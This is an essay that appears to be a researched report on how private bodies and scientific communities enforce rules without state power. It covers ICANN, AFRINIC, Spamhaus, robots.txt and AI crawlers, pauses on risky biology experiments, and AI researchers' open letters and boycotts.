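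ICANN exercises this power through contracts. Each company or non-profit that runs a domain ending such as .org, and each retailer that sells names to the public, signs an agreement with ICANN and pays it fees. ICANN can end the agreement if the other side breaks it. In 2007 it cancelled the accreditation of RegisterFly, a retailer that had failed to renew customers' names. RegisterFly did not hand over its customer records until a federal court ordered it to, and ICANN then moved hundreds of thousands of names to another company. Most of ICANN's money comes from the businesses it supervises, though none of them can end its funding alone.

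The US Department of Commerce used to have a contract with ICANN under which it checked each change to the root zone, the list of top-level domains, before it took effect. In March 2014 the department announced that it would give up this role but would not accept any plan that put other governments or an intergovernmental body in its place. Four US states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge in Texas refused to block it, and the contract expired at the end of September 2016. ICANN now answers to a group representing its participants, which can reject its budget or remove its directors, and governments advise it through a committee.

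ICANN became more independent of the US executive branch, but it is still a California corporation subject to American law. It must obey US courts and economic sanctions, and California's attorney general supervises it as a charity.

Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke .ru and Russia's other top-level domains, and to shut down the copies of the root zone hosted in Russia. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on 2 March, writing that ICANN had to stay neutral and had no "sanction-levying authority". The European address registry also refused to withdraw addresses from Russian networks.

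ICANN could probably have made .ru very hard to reach from abroad, but there were good reasons not to. Removing it would have hurt ordinary Russians, including those looking for news their government did not control. ICANN also has no contract with many country-domain managers that would let it remove their domains as a penalty. Above all, its list of top-level domains matters only because network operators everywhere choose to use the same one. Russia had passed a law in 2019 to build its own domain name system, and a single political removal would have given many other governments a reason to do the same.

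### The sale of .org

In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell the Public Interest Registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The sale would have given the Internet Society an endowment large enough to replace its yearly income from .org and secure the IETF's funding. Charities and campaign groups feared that the new owner would raise prices or give in to pressure to take down their websites. ICANN had removed the cap on .org prices a few months earlier.

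The registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control. ICANN asked for more information and extended its deadline several times. On 15 April 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, urged it to reject the sale, questioned whether Ethos would serve non-profits, and warned that his office would take whatever action it thought necessary to protect them. On 30 April the board refused, citing the registry's change from a non-profit to a business with duties to its investors, and the $360 million of debt it would take on.

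The board might have refused without Becerra's letter, since opposition had been growing for months. But the letter came from the official with legal authority over ICANN, just as the board was about to decide, and it is one of the clearest cases of internet governance operating under the possibility of state intervention. It also gave one US state's government a say over a domain used by charities worldwide.

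### A registry in receivership

AFRINIC, the African Network Information Centre, hands out internet addresses to networks in Africa and the Indian Ocean region. It is a private company in Mauritius whose members are mostly the networks that receive addresses. IPv4 addresses became valuable as they ran out, and companies elsewhere will pay to buy or lease them.

AFRINIC had assigned millions of addresses to Cloud Innovation, a company run by Lu Heng. AFRINIC came to believe the company was misusing them and tried to take them back. Cloud Innovation said it had acquired them legitimately and went to court in Mauritius. In 2021 the court temporarily froze AFRINIC's bank accounts.

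In September 2023, in another case that Cloud Innovation had brought, the Supreme Court of Mauritius put AFRINIC under a receiver, an official who runs a company on a court's behalf. *Africa's Regional Internet Registry, AfriNIC, Under Receivership* (Ndungu, 2023) reported that board elections should follow within six months, but they took two years. When AFRINIC tried to have the receiver removed, Cloud Innovation argued, according to Wilberforce Chambers, that the registry had no lawfully appointed director, and the court kept the receiver in place. Without a board, the registry could not appoint a chief executive or do its main job of assigning addresses.

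Cloud Innovation's influence became an issue in the election too. The Mauritian companies registry had listed it as a member of AFRINIC under company law, and ICANN and an association of Tanzanian internet providers feared that it might control the new board, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AfriNIC's Governance Turmoil* (2025). The court dismissed two challenges on 19 June 2025 and let the vote proceed. The receiver then annulled the election after a dispute over a proxy vote, and the court set a new deadline of 30 September. In July Cloud Innovation asked for AFRINIC to be wound up, according to *July 2025 AFRINIC crisis meeting* (2025) by ISPA, the association of South African internet providers.

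That month the Mauritian government made AFRINIC a "declared company", which allows the state to investigate it. The government's notice, reproduced in *AfriNIC news*, called the process that led to the receivership "legally questionable" and said that two receivers had failed to hold an election in time.

In September 2025 AFRINIC's members finally elected eight directors. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, had endorsed seven of them, according to Briefly's *AFRINIC has elected a board. Now the hard work begins*. The litigation continued, and on 14 May 2026 the court issued an interim order against Cloud Innovation over a claim that judges had approved the leasing of AFRINIC's addresses. It also allowed ICANN to join the winding-up case. AFRINIC (2026) called Cloud Innovation's lawsuits since 2021 frivolous and vexatious.

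AFRINIC had a rule and a means of enforcing it, and it tried to enforce it against a member with a great deal of money at stake. It failed because the addresses were worth enough to pay for years of litigation, and because one national court could freeze its accounts and decide who ran it. The IETF is a less attractive target because it takes nothing away from anyone, so nobody has millions of dollars to recover from it. Since 2024, the five registries have been working on new rules for recognising a registry and, if necessary, replacing it.

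### Spamhaus and the mail providers

Steve Linford founded Spamhaus in London in 1998. Its researchers list internet addresses that send unsolicited bulk email, and mail servers check these lists through the same directory system used for domain names. When a message arrives, the receiving server looks up the sender's address, which takes a fraction of a second, and usually rejects the message if the address is listed.

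Spamhaus gets its power from the thousands of mail providers that have each decided to consult its lists, because sorting junk mail is expensive and the lists identify it well. It has no contract with the senders and cannot block messages itself. If it listed too many innocent senders, the providers' customers would complain about missing mail and the providers could switch to another list. This is a check on mistakes, though a wrongly listed business may suffer before enough people notice.

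e360 Insight, an Illinois email marketing company that Spamhaus had listed, sued Spamhaus in 2006 for defamation and interference with its business. Spamhaus responded at first but then stopped defending the case, arguing that a US court had no authority over a British organisation. The judge entered a default judgment of about $11.7 million and ordered Spamhaus to stop listing the company. Spamhaus ignored the order, and e360 asked the judge to have Spamhaus's domain name suspended. ICANN said it had no power to do this, and the judge declined to order it.

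In 2007 an appeals court upheld the default judgment against Spamhaus but threw out the $11.7 million in damages, since nobody had examined e360's figures. After a trial on damages, the judge awarded e360 $27,002. In 2011 the appeals court cut this to $3, one dollar for each of three claims, because e360 had repeatedly failed to produce evidence of its losses in time. Spamhaus had lost by default, so no court decided whether listing e360 had been justified. A better-prepared plaintiff, or one suing in Spamhaus's own country, might have done it more harm.

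In March 2013, after Spamhaus added the Dutch hosting company CyberBunker to its blocklist, attackers flooded Spamhaus's website with one of the largest volumes of junk traffic recorded up to then.

Spamhaus comes closer than the IETF or ICANN to being a private body that finds and penalizes violations without help from a state. Its advantage is that providers already wanted to block junk mail, so they lose nothing by following its judgment. It would have much less influence if it asked them to block senders whose messages their customers wanted.

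### AI crawlers and robots.txt

Website owners have tried to use a voluntary rule to control AI companies, which gather training data with crawlers, programs that automatically visit and copy web pages. In 1994 Martijn Koster, a Dutch software engineer, proposed that websites publish a file called robots.txt, listing unwanted crawlers and the pages that crawlers should not visit. Search engines adopted the convention, partly because site owners who felt mistreated could block them and partly because both sides gained from search traffic. The IETF made it a standard only in 2022, as RFC 9309, which states that the rules are not a form of access authorisation, so a crawler that never reads the file still receives the pages.

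A crawler that ignores a website's robots.txt file can still connect to the site, so interoperability does not depend on compliance. In a 2025 study, Taein Kim and colleagues at Duke University changed the robots.txt files on their university's websites and watched 130 self-identified crawlers over 40 days. The crawlers were less likely to comply as the instructions became stricter, and some kinds, including those that fetch pages for AI search tools, rarely checked the file. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies for access, found that the share of AI crawler requests that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit profits from publishers' worries about crawlers, but the rise it reports is in line with the Duke finding. Both counts can miss crawlers that disguise themselves as ordinary browsers.

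Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects roughly a fifth of the world's websites, now does some of the enforcement. In July 2025 it began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers. The next month it accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawlers to get round such blocks, and removed Perplexity from its list of trusted bots. Perplexity denied this and said that Cloudflare had misattributed the traffic. Cloudflare's role resembles that of Spamhaus, except that Cloudflare is a business with plans to sell crawlers access to websites.

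European law gives internet standards another kind of force. Copyright holders in the EU can reserve their rights against automated copying of online content if they do so in a suitable form, such as a machine-readable one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits its signatories to obey robots.txt as the IETF defined it.

The robots.txt file lets a site owner block a crawler but has no terms for specifying how the content may be used. A newspaper, for example, may want to appear in search results but not in training data. The IETF set up its AI Preferences working group in January 2025 to define such terms, as its *Progress on AI Preferences* (2025) explains. Paul Keller of Open Future, a European think tank, and Martin Thomson of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, edit the draft that defines the terms. Thomson and Gary Illyes of Google wrote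 a companion draft on how to attach them to web pages.

The IETF's AI Preferences working group planned to finish in August 2025, but a last call failed, and the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* records that the deadline moved to August 2026. An AI-written summary of the next meeting described the work as "back to square one", though the group does not treat the summary as authoritative. Participants disagreed about all the proposed terms, including "AI output", but they agreed that search should no longer count as part of it. The IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026) shows that participants at a March 2026 meeting were still arguing over whether the definition of training should include fine-tuning, which means adapting an existing model to a narrower task.

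The chairs responded by narrowing their aims. At the IETF's main meeting that month, Mark Nottingham reported that the group had removed many of the contentious terms but was making little progress between meetings (IETF, 2026). In April, participants discussed how a private agreement, such as a publisher's licence with an AI company, should override the general signal (IETF, *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes*, 2026).

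Keller and Thomson's (2026) *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, an IETF draft dated 27 April 2026, carries a notice in capital letters that its contents do not reflect consensus. In late July, a month before the deadline, it was still the latest version, and the companion draft had already expired. IETF drafts expire after six months, so the April text was valid only until 30 October 2026. Rough consensus worked for protocols because engineers from rival companies all needed their products to connect. Publishers and AI companies have no such shared need, and an AI company loses nothing if the group never finishes.

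## Biologists' limits on dangerous experiments, 2012–2026

Unlike website owners, who can block a crawler that ignores robots.txt, biologists cannot block a colleague's experiment that seems dangerous to them. They have instead appealed to one another in public since the Asilomar conference of 1975, whose rules NIH enforced through its grants. From 2012 they called for restraint in bird flu research, editing human embryos and building bacteria from mirror-image molecules. In 2021 they loosened an older limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory.

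### Sixty days that became a year

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2012 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. It did not pass easily from person to person, and two teams wanted to know whether mutations could change that. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo each made versions that spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They thought knowing the mutations would help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain in poultry. Critics feared a virus would escape, or somebody would copy the method.

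On 20 December 2011 the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* to print only the main conclusions of the two studies they were about to publish. It was following the advice of its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, according to Nature's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). A month later 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on making H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals and on experiments with live ones that already spread among ferrets.

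The stated purpose of the pause was to give governments and international organisations time to talk. Fouchier admitted in an interview quoted in CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) that the researchers were also motivated by worry that a government might stop the work. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had sponsored both studies, said the researchers were also uneasy about a pause with no end date. NIH and the other US agencies that funded or carried out such research promised to observe the pause too, so it had the main funder's backing from the first day.

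The pause covered experiments but not publication. In March the advisory board reviewed revised manuscripts and dropped its objection to publishing them, though it was divided over Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his paper abroad, and granted it. Both studies had appeared by late June, during the pause. *Freeze on mutant-flu research set to thaw* (Butler, 2012) reported that Fouchier's study showed that as few as five mutations let the virus travel through the air between ferrets. Some scientists told Butler that the risk of an accident would multiply when more laboratories took up the work.

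The researchers extended the pause while national authorities reviewed the safety of their laboratories. Dutch advisers were satisfied with Fouchier's existing enhanced level-3 laboratory, while Canada's public health agency wanted level 4, the highest, for any H5N1 virus that could spread efficiently between people. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, argued that researchers with their governments' approval should resume work. In January 2013 Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, declared the moratorium over, saying that some countries had met its aims and others nearly had. They asked laboratories in the United States, and US-funded laboratories abroad, to wait for the US government's rules.

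Nobody reported a breach during that year. But the people who started the pause also decided what it covered and when it had served its purpose, and critics who wanted it to last longer had no vote.

The next pause came from the government. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories in the United States mishandled anthrax and H5N1, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. In July, a group of scientists including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called for a halt to experiments that create germs that could cause a pandemic until someone had properly weighed the risks. Another group defended the research. That October, the White House stopped new federal money for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals, and asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. NIH halted 21 projects and later let ten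 continue. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when a new review system replaced it.

Government control has tightened since. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that gives a germ new and harmful abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the order came just before a 2024 policy was due to take effect, and that universities had drawn up plans to comply with that policy. The U.S. government released the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 28 July 2026, and officials planned for it to take effect in mid-November.

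The new policy bans federal money for seven kinds of experiment on any pathogen, including making one more transmissible and reviving an extinct one such as the 1918 flu. An independent government committee, rather than the funding agencies, reviews doubtful cases. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding and be barred from new federal life-science grants for up to five years. These details are from Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the American dispute. Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter oversight for years, said the vague wording could make the policy both too loose and too strict. About half of the 40 projects suspended since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The government needs a new law from Congress to control privately funded work.

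### The edited babies

CRISPR, which researchers turned into a gene-editing tool in 2012, uses a short guide molecule to find a matching stretch of DNA and an enzyme to cut it there. The cell repairs the cut, and a researcher can use the repair to change the gene. Unlike an edit to a patient's blood cells, an edit to an embryo can reach the future child's eggs or sperm and pass to later generations, so biologists call it heritable, or germline, editing.

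In January 2015, 18 people, most of them biologists, met in Napa, California, to discuss human germline editing. David Baltimore and Paul Berg, who had helped organise Asilomar, helped write the paper that followed in *Science*. They wanted scientists to "strongly discourage" any clinical use of germline editing but to continue laboratory research. In December nearly 500 people attended an international summit in Washington, whose organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead with clinical use until the safety questions were settled and there was broad agreement in society. The organisers could not punish anyone who went ahead.

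Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, predicted that copying Asilomar would not work. A precautionary ban is temporary only if researchers can safely find out how big the danger is. In the 1970s they could study recombinant bacteria in sealed cabinets and relax the rules as the results came in. With an edited embryo in a dish, they can check whether the enzyme cut in the right place, but they can learn the edit's full effects over a lifetime only by creating a person who carries it.

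In November 2018, on the eve of the second international summit on human genome editing, a reporter found a Chinese registry entry for a trial by He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen. He Jiankui then announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A court later disclosed that a third gene-edited baby had been born.

Several American scientists had known about He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment before it became public. Matthew Porteus, a gene-therapy researcher at Stanford, said that He Jiankui told him of the plan in February 2018 and that he called it reckless. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He's company, heard about the pregnancy by email in April. Mello objected and asked to be left out of it, but stayed on as an adviser until the news broke. They disapproved in private, like doctors who assume that somebody else will report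 an incompetent colleague. They also had no obvious place to report him, since the gene-editing summit was an event and not an organisation. In 2021 a World Health Organization committee recommended a system for reporting such experiments.

China's government punished He Jiankui. His university dismissed him in January 2019, and that December a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Neither he nor his two convicted colleagues had a doctor's licence. China's 2003 rules on embryo research forbade what he had done but carried no penalty, so prosecutors relied on the charge of practising without a licence. China later added a specific crime for such work to its criminal code.

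### Companies that want to try again

In March 2019 Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on the clinical use of heritable genome editing. They asked each government to pledge to allow no such use for a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which it could decide for itself. Some leading scientists preferred to set detailed conditions, and a commission of the US and British academies did so in 2020.

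The commission's main technical worry was mosaicism, in which CRISPR edits some of an embryo's cells and misses others. A clinic can remove only a few cells for testing without destroying the embryo, so those cells may test clean while others contain mistakes.

In May 2025, three organisations asked for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. One was the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, whose members include companies that sell gene therapies. These companies edit the cells of patients who are already ill, and another scandal over edited babies could frighten those patients away and lead to tougher laws. The three organisations' leaders thought the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade.

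Bootstrap Bio, a Californian start-up, was raising money in June 2025 for editing embryos to prevent disease and produce desirable traits, according to Bloomberg's *'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025). In August the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about a company she called the Manhattan Project, the first to announce such plans publicly. It became Manhattan Genomics, then closed in March 2026 after what Tie called "co-founder conflict". She opened Origin Genomics the same month. Origin Genomics promises to correct severe inherited diseases, work only in the United States and submit its research to an independent ethics board.

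Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has invested in another start-up, Preventive. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), Preventive has considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates, and a founder of Bootstrap Bio has talked of testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. In May 2026, *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) still described edited babies as an aim of Preventive and Origin, and neither company had announced a pregnancy.

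Federal law is the main obstacle to trials involving edited embryos in the United States. Every year for about a decade, Congress has used a rider in its spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering these trials, which are illegal without the agency's permission. Manhattan Genomics campaigned to change the rider.

The Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard, a private research institute, also licenses several of the best gene-editing tools, and its written licences forbid human germline use. A company that ignored this would risk a lawsuit over the contract or the patents, but universities and other non-profits need no written licence for their own internal research.

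The medical market for embryo editing is tiny. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can already use IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. Undark cites a 2019 estimate, covering 19 single-gene disorders, that fewer than a dozen US births a year involve parents for whom every embryo would be affected. In a talk in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, who co-founded a company called Nucleostream, showed a slide stating that germline modification was "Only for Enhancement". He also suggested that a well-funded group could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Geneticists doubt that editing could do much for intelligence, which depends on very many genes as well as upbringing.

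In 2026 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, on human embryos not intended for pregnancy. Most of the embryos were mosaics. In Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*, Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, said that a "gentleman's agreement" had kept such work rare in American universities and that the Columbia team may have broken it. The terms of any such agreement were never clear, since the 2015 appeals had encouraged laboratory research, a group in Oregon had published work on edited embryos in 2017, and Egli's team had ethical approval. Egli says the toxicity his team found is a reason not to use the method for enhancement.

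Congress bars federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, so NIH had no grant to withdraw. The team's funders included a Czech research institute, a New York foundation and Genomic Prediction, a company that sells genetic tests for IVF embryos.

### The fourteen-day limit

Egli's embryos were days old. Another rule governs how long researchers may keep an embryo alive in a dish. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a limit of 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point a line of cells called the primitive streak appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins, so this is the earliest stage at which one can identify a single future individual. Parliament made the limit law in 1990. In the United States it had no legal force, but universities, journals and funders adopted it through professional guidelines, including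 those of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR).

For three decades researchers could follow the 14-day rule on human embryos without giving up any experiments, because embryos died in the dish after about a week. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept some alive for 12 or 13 days, and ended the experiments because of the rule. Many researchers wanted to continue past day 14. Organs begin to form in the following two weeks, many pregnancies fail around then, and scientists have few embryos of that age to study.

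In May 2021, when no laboratory had yet reported growing a human embryo past day 14, the ISSCR took such experiments off its forbidden list and set no new limit. It asked national academies, funders and regulators to lead a public discussion, and said that specialist review committees could consider individual proposals where there was broad public support and local law allowed them.

The society's conditions are demanding, but the people who wrote the new text were mostly scientists in or near the field, and they removed a firm prohibition five years after it began to restrict research. British embryologists gained nothing from the change. The UK's fertility regulator proposed a 28-day limit in 2024, but only Parliament can enact it. Researchers made the same arguments on both sides of the Atlantic, but in Britain they have to convince people who don't do the research.

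### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite versions, and some hoped eventually to assemble a whole bacterium from them. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it.

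Alarm about mirror life began at Open Philanthropy, a US foundation. Somebody in its biosecurity group suggested looking into the risks, and in 2019 the foundation began paying for biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt of MIT that covered the subject, according to Ornes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. That same year, the US National Science Foundation awarded $3 million to a group that planned to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

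Recipients of that grant were among the scientists who published a warning in *Science* in December 2024. Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, two biochemists who had once hoped to help create mirror life, also signed. The group concluded that nobody should make mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe. They thought creating one was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments. John Glass, a co-author, said that none of them could think of a countermeasure good enough to protect the biosphere. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist in Texas, told *Scientific American* ("Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn") that mirror bacteria would compete badly with natural ones and not survive well. He also questioned raising an alarm so early.

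No one is known to have broken the voluntary restraint on creating mirror life. At the anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. Two of the campaign's leaders wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist who still aimed to create it. They added that self-restraint would not be enough once the technology existed, because a determined person could then build the organism regardless of what others had promised.

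Funders acted before governments did. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several US funders have ruled out paying for attempts to create mirror life. Britain's public research funder issued guidance, and a UNESCO committee called for a moratorium. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed that scientists and funders first make voluntary commitments under an international code, and that governments then regulate the key technologies. The US policy of July 2026 skipped ahead by adding mirror life to the seven kinds of research that can't receive federal money. Huxiu reported that September that no government had yet passed a law against creating it.

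### Why some pauses last

Adamala and Kay gave up an experiment that they could not yet do. Fouchier already had trained staff, an approved laboratory and viruses in the freezer, so each month of the flu pause kept his group from producing results it could have published. When an experiment is years away, nobody knows which laboratory would do it first, so no one has to concede it to a particular rival. Companies have not yet taken investors' money for the work, and students have not started theses on it. The 14-day limit on growing human embryos was similarly easy to accept until 2016.

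Such limits also work better when few people can do the work. In 2012 the heads of the main laboratories making contagious H5N1 could all sign one letter, and a handful of public agencies paid for most of their research. Anyone who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing the result without revealing the breach. CRISPR is cheap, and thousands of laboratories have it. He Jiankui needed little more than embryos, volunteers and a clinic, and no letter could have been signed by everyone with access to those.

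The flu pause did not become permanent, even though few researchers were involved and there was no product to sell. The researchers had agreed to stop for a discussion, and they decided when it was over. The government's pause, which they could not end, lasted three times as long. A moratorium controlled by the people it restricts is best suited to giving someone else time to write a rule.

Commerce brings in people who lose money by waiting. A start-up has to show its investors progress before its cash runs out, and it can move to a country with weaker rules more easily than a university can. Tie told the *Guardian* that there was "no way to stop this" (Kleeman 2026, *'There is no way to stop this'*). A founder has an obvious interest in saying so, but Cobb, a historian of genetics, also argues in a report on the Asilomar anniversary that a technology should be debated before it becomes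 a commercial reality (Cobb 2025, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*). Established companies can support limits if they have another product to protect, as the gene-therapy firms did.

A new technology is easy to control but hard to judge, and by the time people understand it, it is hard to control. Philosophers of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma. Rules made early can therefore be mistaken, as with the Asilomar rules of 1975, which turned out to be stricter than necessary. Overly strict limits on mirror bacteria would do little harm for now, because the field is small and hardly anyone wants to build them.

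Limits on mirror-life research may become more expensive. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists could develop mirror life in 10 to 30 years, and laboratories have already made mirror versions of some enzymes. Mirror proteins are attractive as drugs because they last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune responses (BBC Science Focus). Drug companies therefore have reasons to pay for the tools needed to make a mirror cell, even if none of them wants the cell. Banning mirror bacteria would cost these companies nothing, but limiting the tools would reduce their sales, so scientists will probably argue mostly about which tools to restrict.

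## Open letters, boycotts and ratings by AI researchers, 2015–2026

Biologists who wanted to stop an experiment could often turn to public funders, because most of their colleagues depended on public grants. But companies fund the most advanced AI work themselves and publish as much of it as they like. AI researchers who want to restrain these companies can still choose whom to work with, decide what their conferences accept and speak out in public, and they have tried all three since 2015.

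### Principles agreed at Asilomar

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, held an invitation-only conference on AI at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. As Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, describe it, AI researchers and entrepreneurs met there for two and a half days with some economists, lawyers and philosophers, and produced 23 voluntary principles. The organisers kept a principle only if at least 90% of participants supported it, which helps to explain why most are too general to break. One of the more pointed asks teams building AI to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Leaders of AI companies signed, and so did Yann LeCun, then director of Facebook's AI research laboratory, who is sceptical that AI threatens human survival, according to *What open letters have been written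 about AI safety?*

The signatories of the Asilomar AI Principles made these demands of themselves and appointed nobody to interpret the principles or check compliance. Companies whose leaders had signed still raced one another. California's legislature endorsed the principles in a nonbinding resolution in 2018, and Blue and Hogan say they set the agenda for later lists of AI principles.

Blue and Hogan think the principles did harm by strengthening industry's hold on the rules. They object that people with a financial stake in AI set the terms on which everyone else would discuss regulating it. The conference left out prominent critics of the industry, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender. Blue and Hogan also think its interest in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, drew attention away from discrimination and surveillance by existing systems. They quote Paul Berg's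 2008 warning that scientists from publicly funded institutions had to act early, because once corporate scientists dominated a field it would "simply be too late".

Their account of who took part is hard to dispute. Their claim about the principles' effect is weaker, because they identify no law that the principles delayed or softened, and the companies would have controlled their own models anyway. Superintelligence also looks less like a distraction now that more than a thousand employees of AI companies have warned about losing control of self-improving systems.

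### The KAIST boycott

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, helped organise a 2015 letter in which thousands of AI and robotics researchers asked for a ban on offensive weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. In 2018 Walsh turned to a smaller target, KAIST, a leading South Korean science university. That February it had opened a centre for AI and defence with Hanwha Systems, an arms manufacturer, and press reports said the centre would work on autonomous weapons.

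On 4 April, 57 researchers from nearly 30 countries announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or join its research projects. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI. They would continue the boycott until the university's president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The president, Shin Sung-chul, quickly replied that KAIST had no intention of developing such weapons, and the researchers ended the boycott on 9 April.

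A university needs the esteem of other researchers, who review its papers, take on its graduates and collaborate with its staff. A prolonged boycott by some of the field's best-known people would have made KAIST a worse place to work. The signatories gave up very little, since most of them could easily avoid one university, and Shin could satisfy them with a statement. The centre stayed open and nobody arranged to inspect its work, so the boycott secured a public promise but no way to check it. Hanwha sells to armed forces, so it had much less to fear from an academic boycott.

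Later that month researchers began another boycott, which more than 3,000 people eventually joined. They pledged not to write, review or edit for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that would charge for access. It opened in January 2019 and found enough authors among people who had not signed, since a paper in a *Nature* journal helps a career.

### What a conference can refuse

AI researchers publish mainly through a few large annual conferences, and employers pay close attention to who gets papers accepted. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, began requiring a statement of each paper's broader impact, including its ethical aspects and possible consequences for society. Reviewers could also refer a paper to ethics specialists.

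Authors submitted about 9,500 papers that year. The organisers sent 13 technically acceptable papers to ethics review and rejected four on ethical grounds. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues later analysed the impact statements in the accepted papers and found that authors discussed benefits more readily than harms. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors state, among other things, whether they have discussed potential negative effects. They may answer no and explain why.

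The rule made thousands of people write about consequences at least once. It is much less clear that it changed what they worked on, because a conference can only withhold credit after the research is finished, whereas NIH could refuse to fund an experiment before it began.

Frontier AI companies have also grown less dependent on that credit. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left details of the model's size, training data and computing power out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. Companies now usually describe their new models in documents they publish themselves, often called system cards. Their staff still submit papers on particular techniques, but the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had begun holding back some strategic papers for six months.

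There seems to be no reliable count of how much frontier AI work goes through peer review, though almost none of the work on flagship models does. One exception is the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, which *Nature* published in September 2025, describing R1 as the first major large language model to undergo peer review. The referees got DeepSeek to explain more about its training data and safety tests. But DeepSeek had released R1 as an open-weight model in January, so rejecting the paper would not have kept the model from anyone.

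### Asking the companies to pause

About a week after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months and use the time to write shared safety protocols with outside experts. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Blue and Hogan report that more than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Hardly any leaders of AI companies did. The best-known exception was Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

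No major company announced a pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in April that the letter lacked technical detail and that his company was not then training GPT-5, though it was still extending GPT-4. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, which it released in December. Any company that paused would have accepted a loss that its rivals might not share, and most of the signatories could not withhold anything the companies needed. The 57 people who boycotted KAIST had more influence than these 30,000 because the university wanted to work with them.

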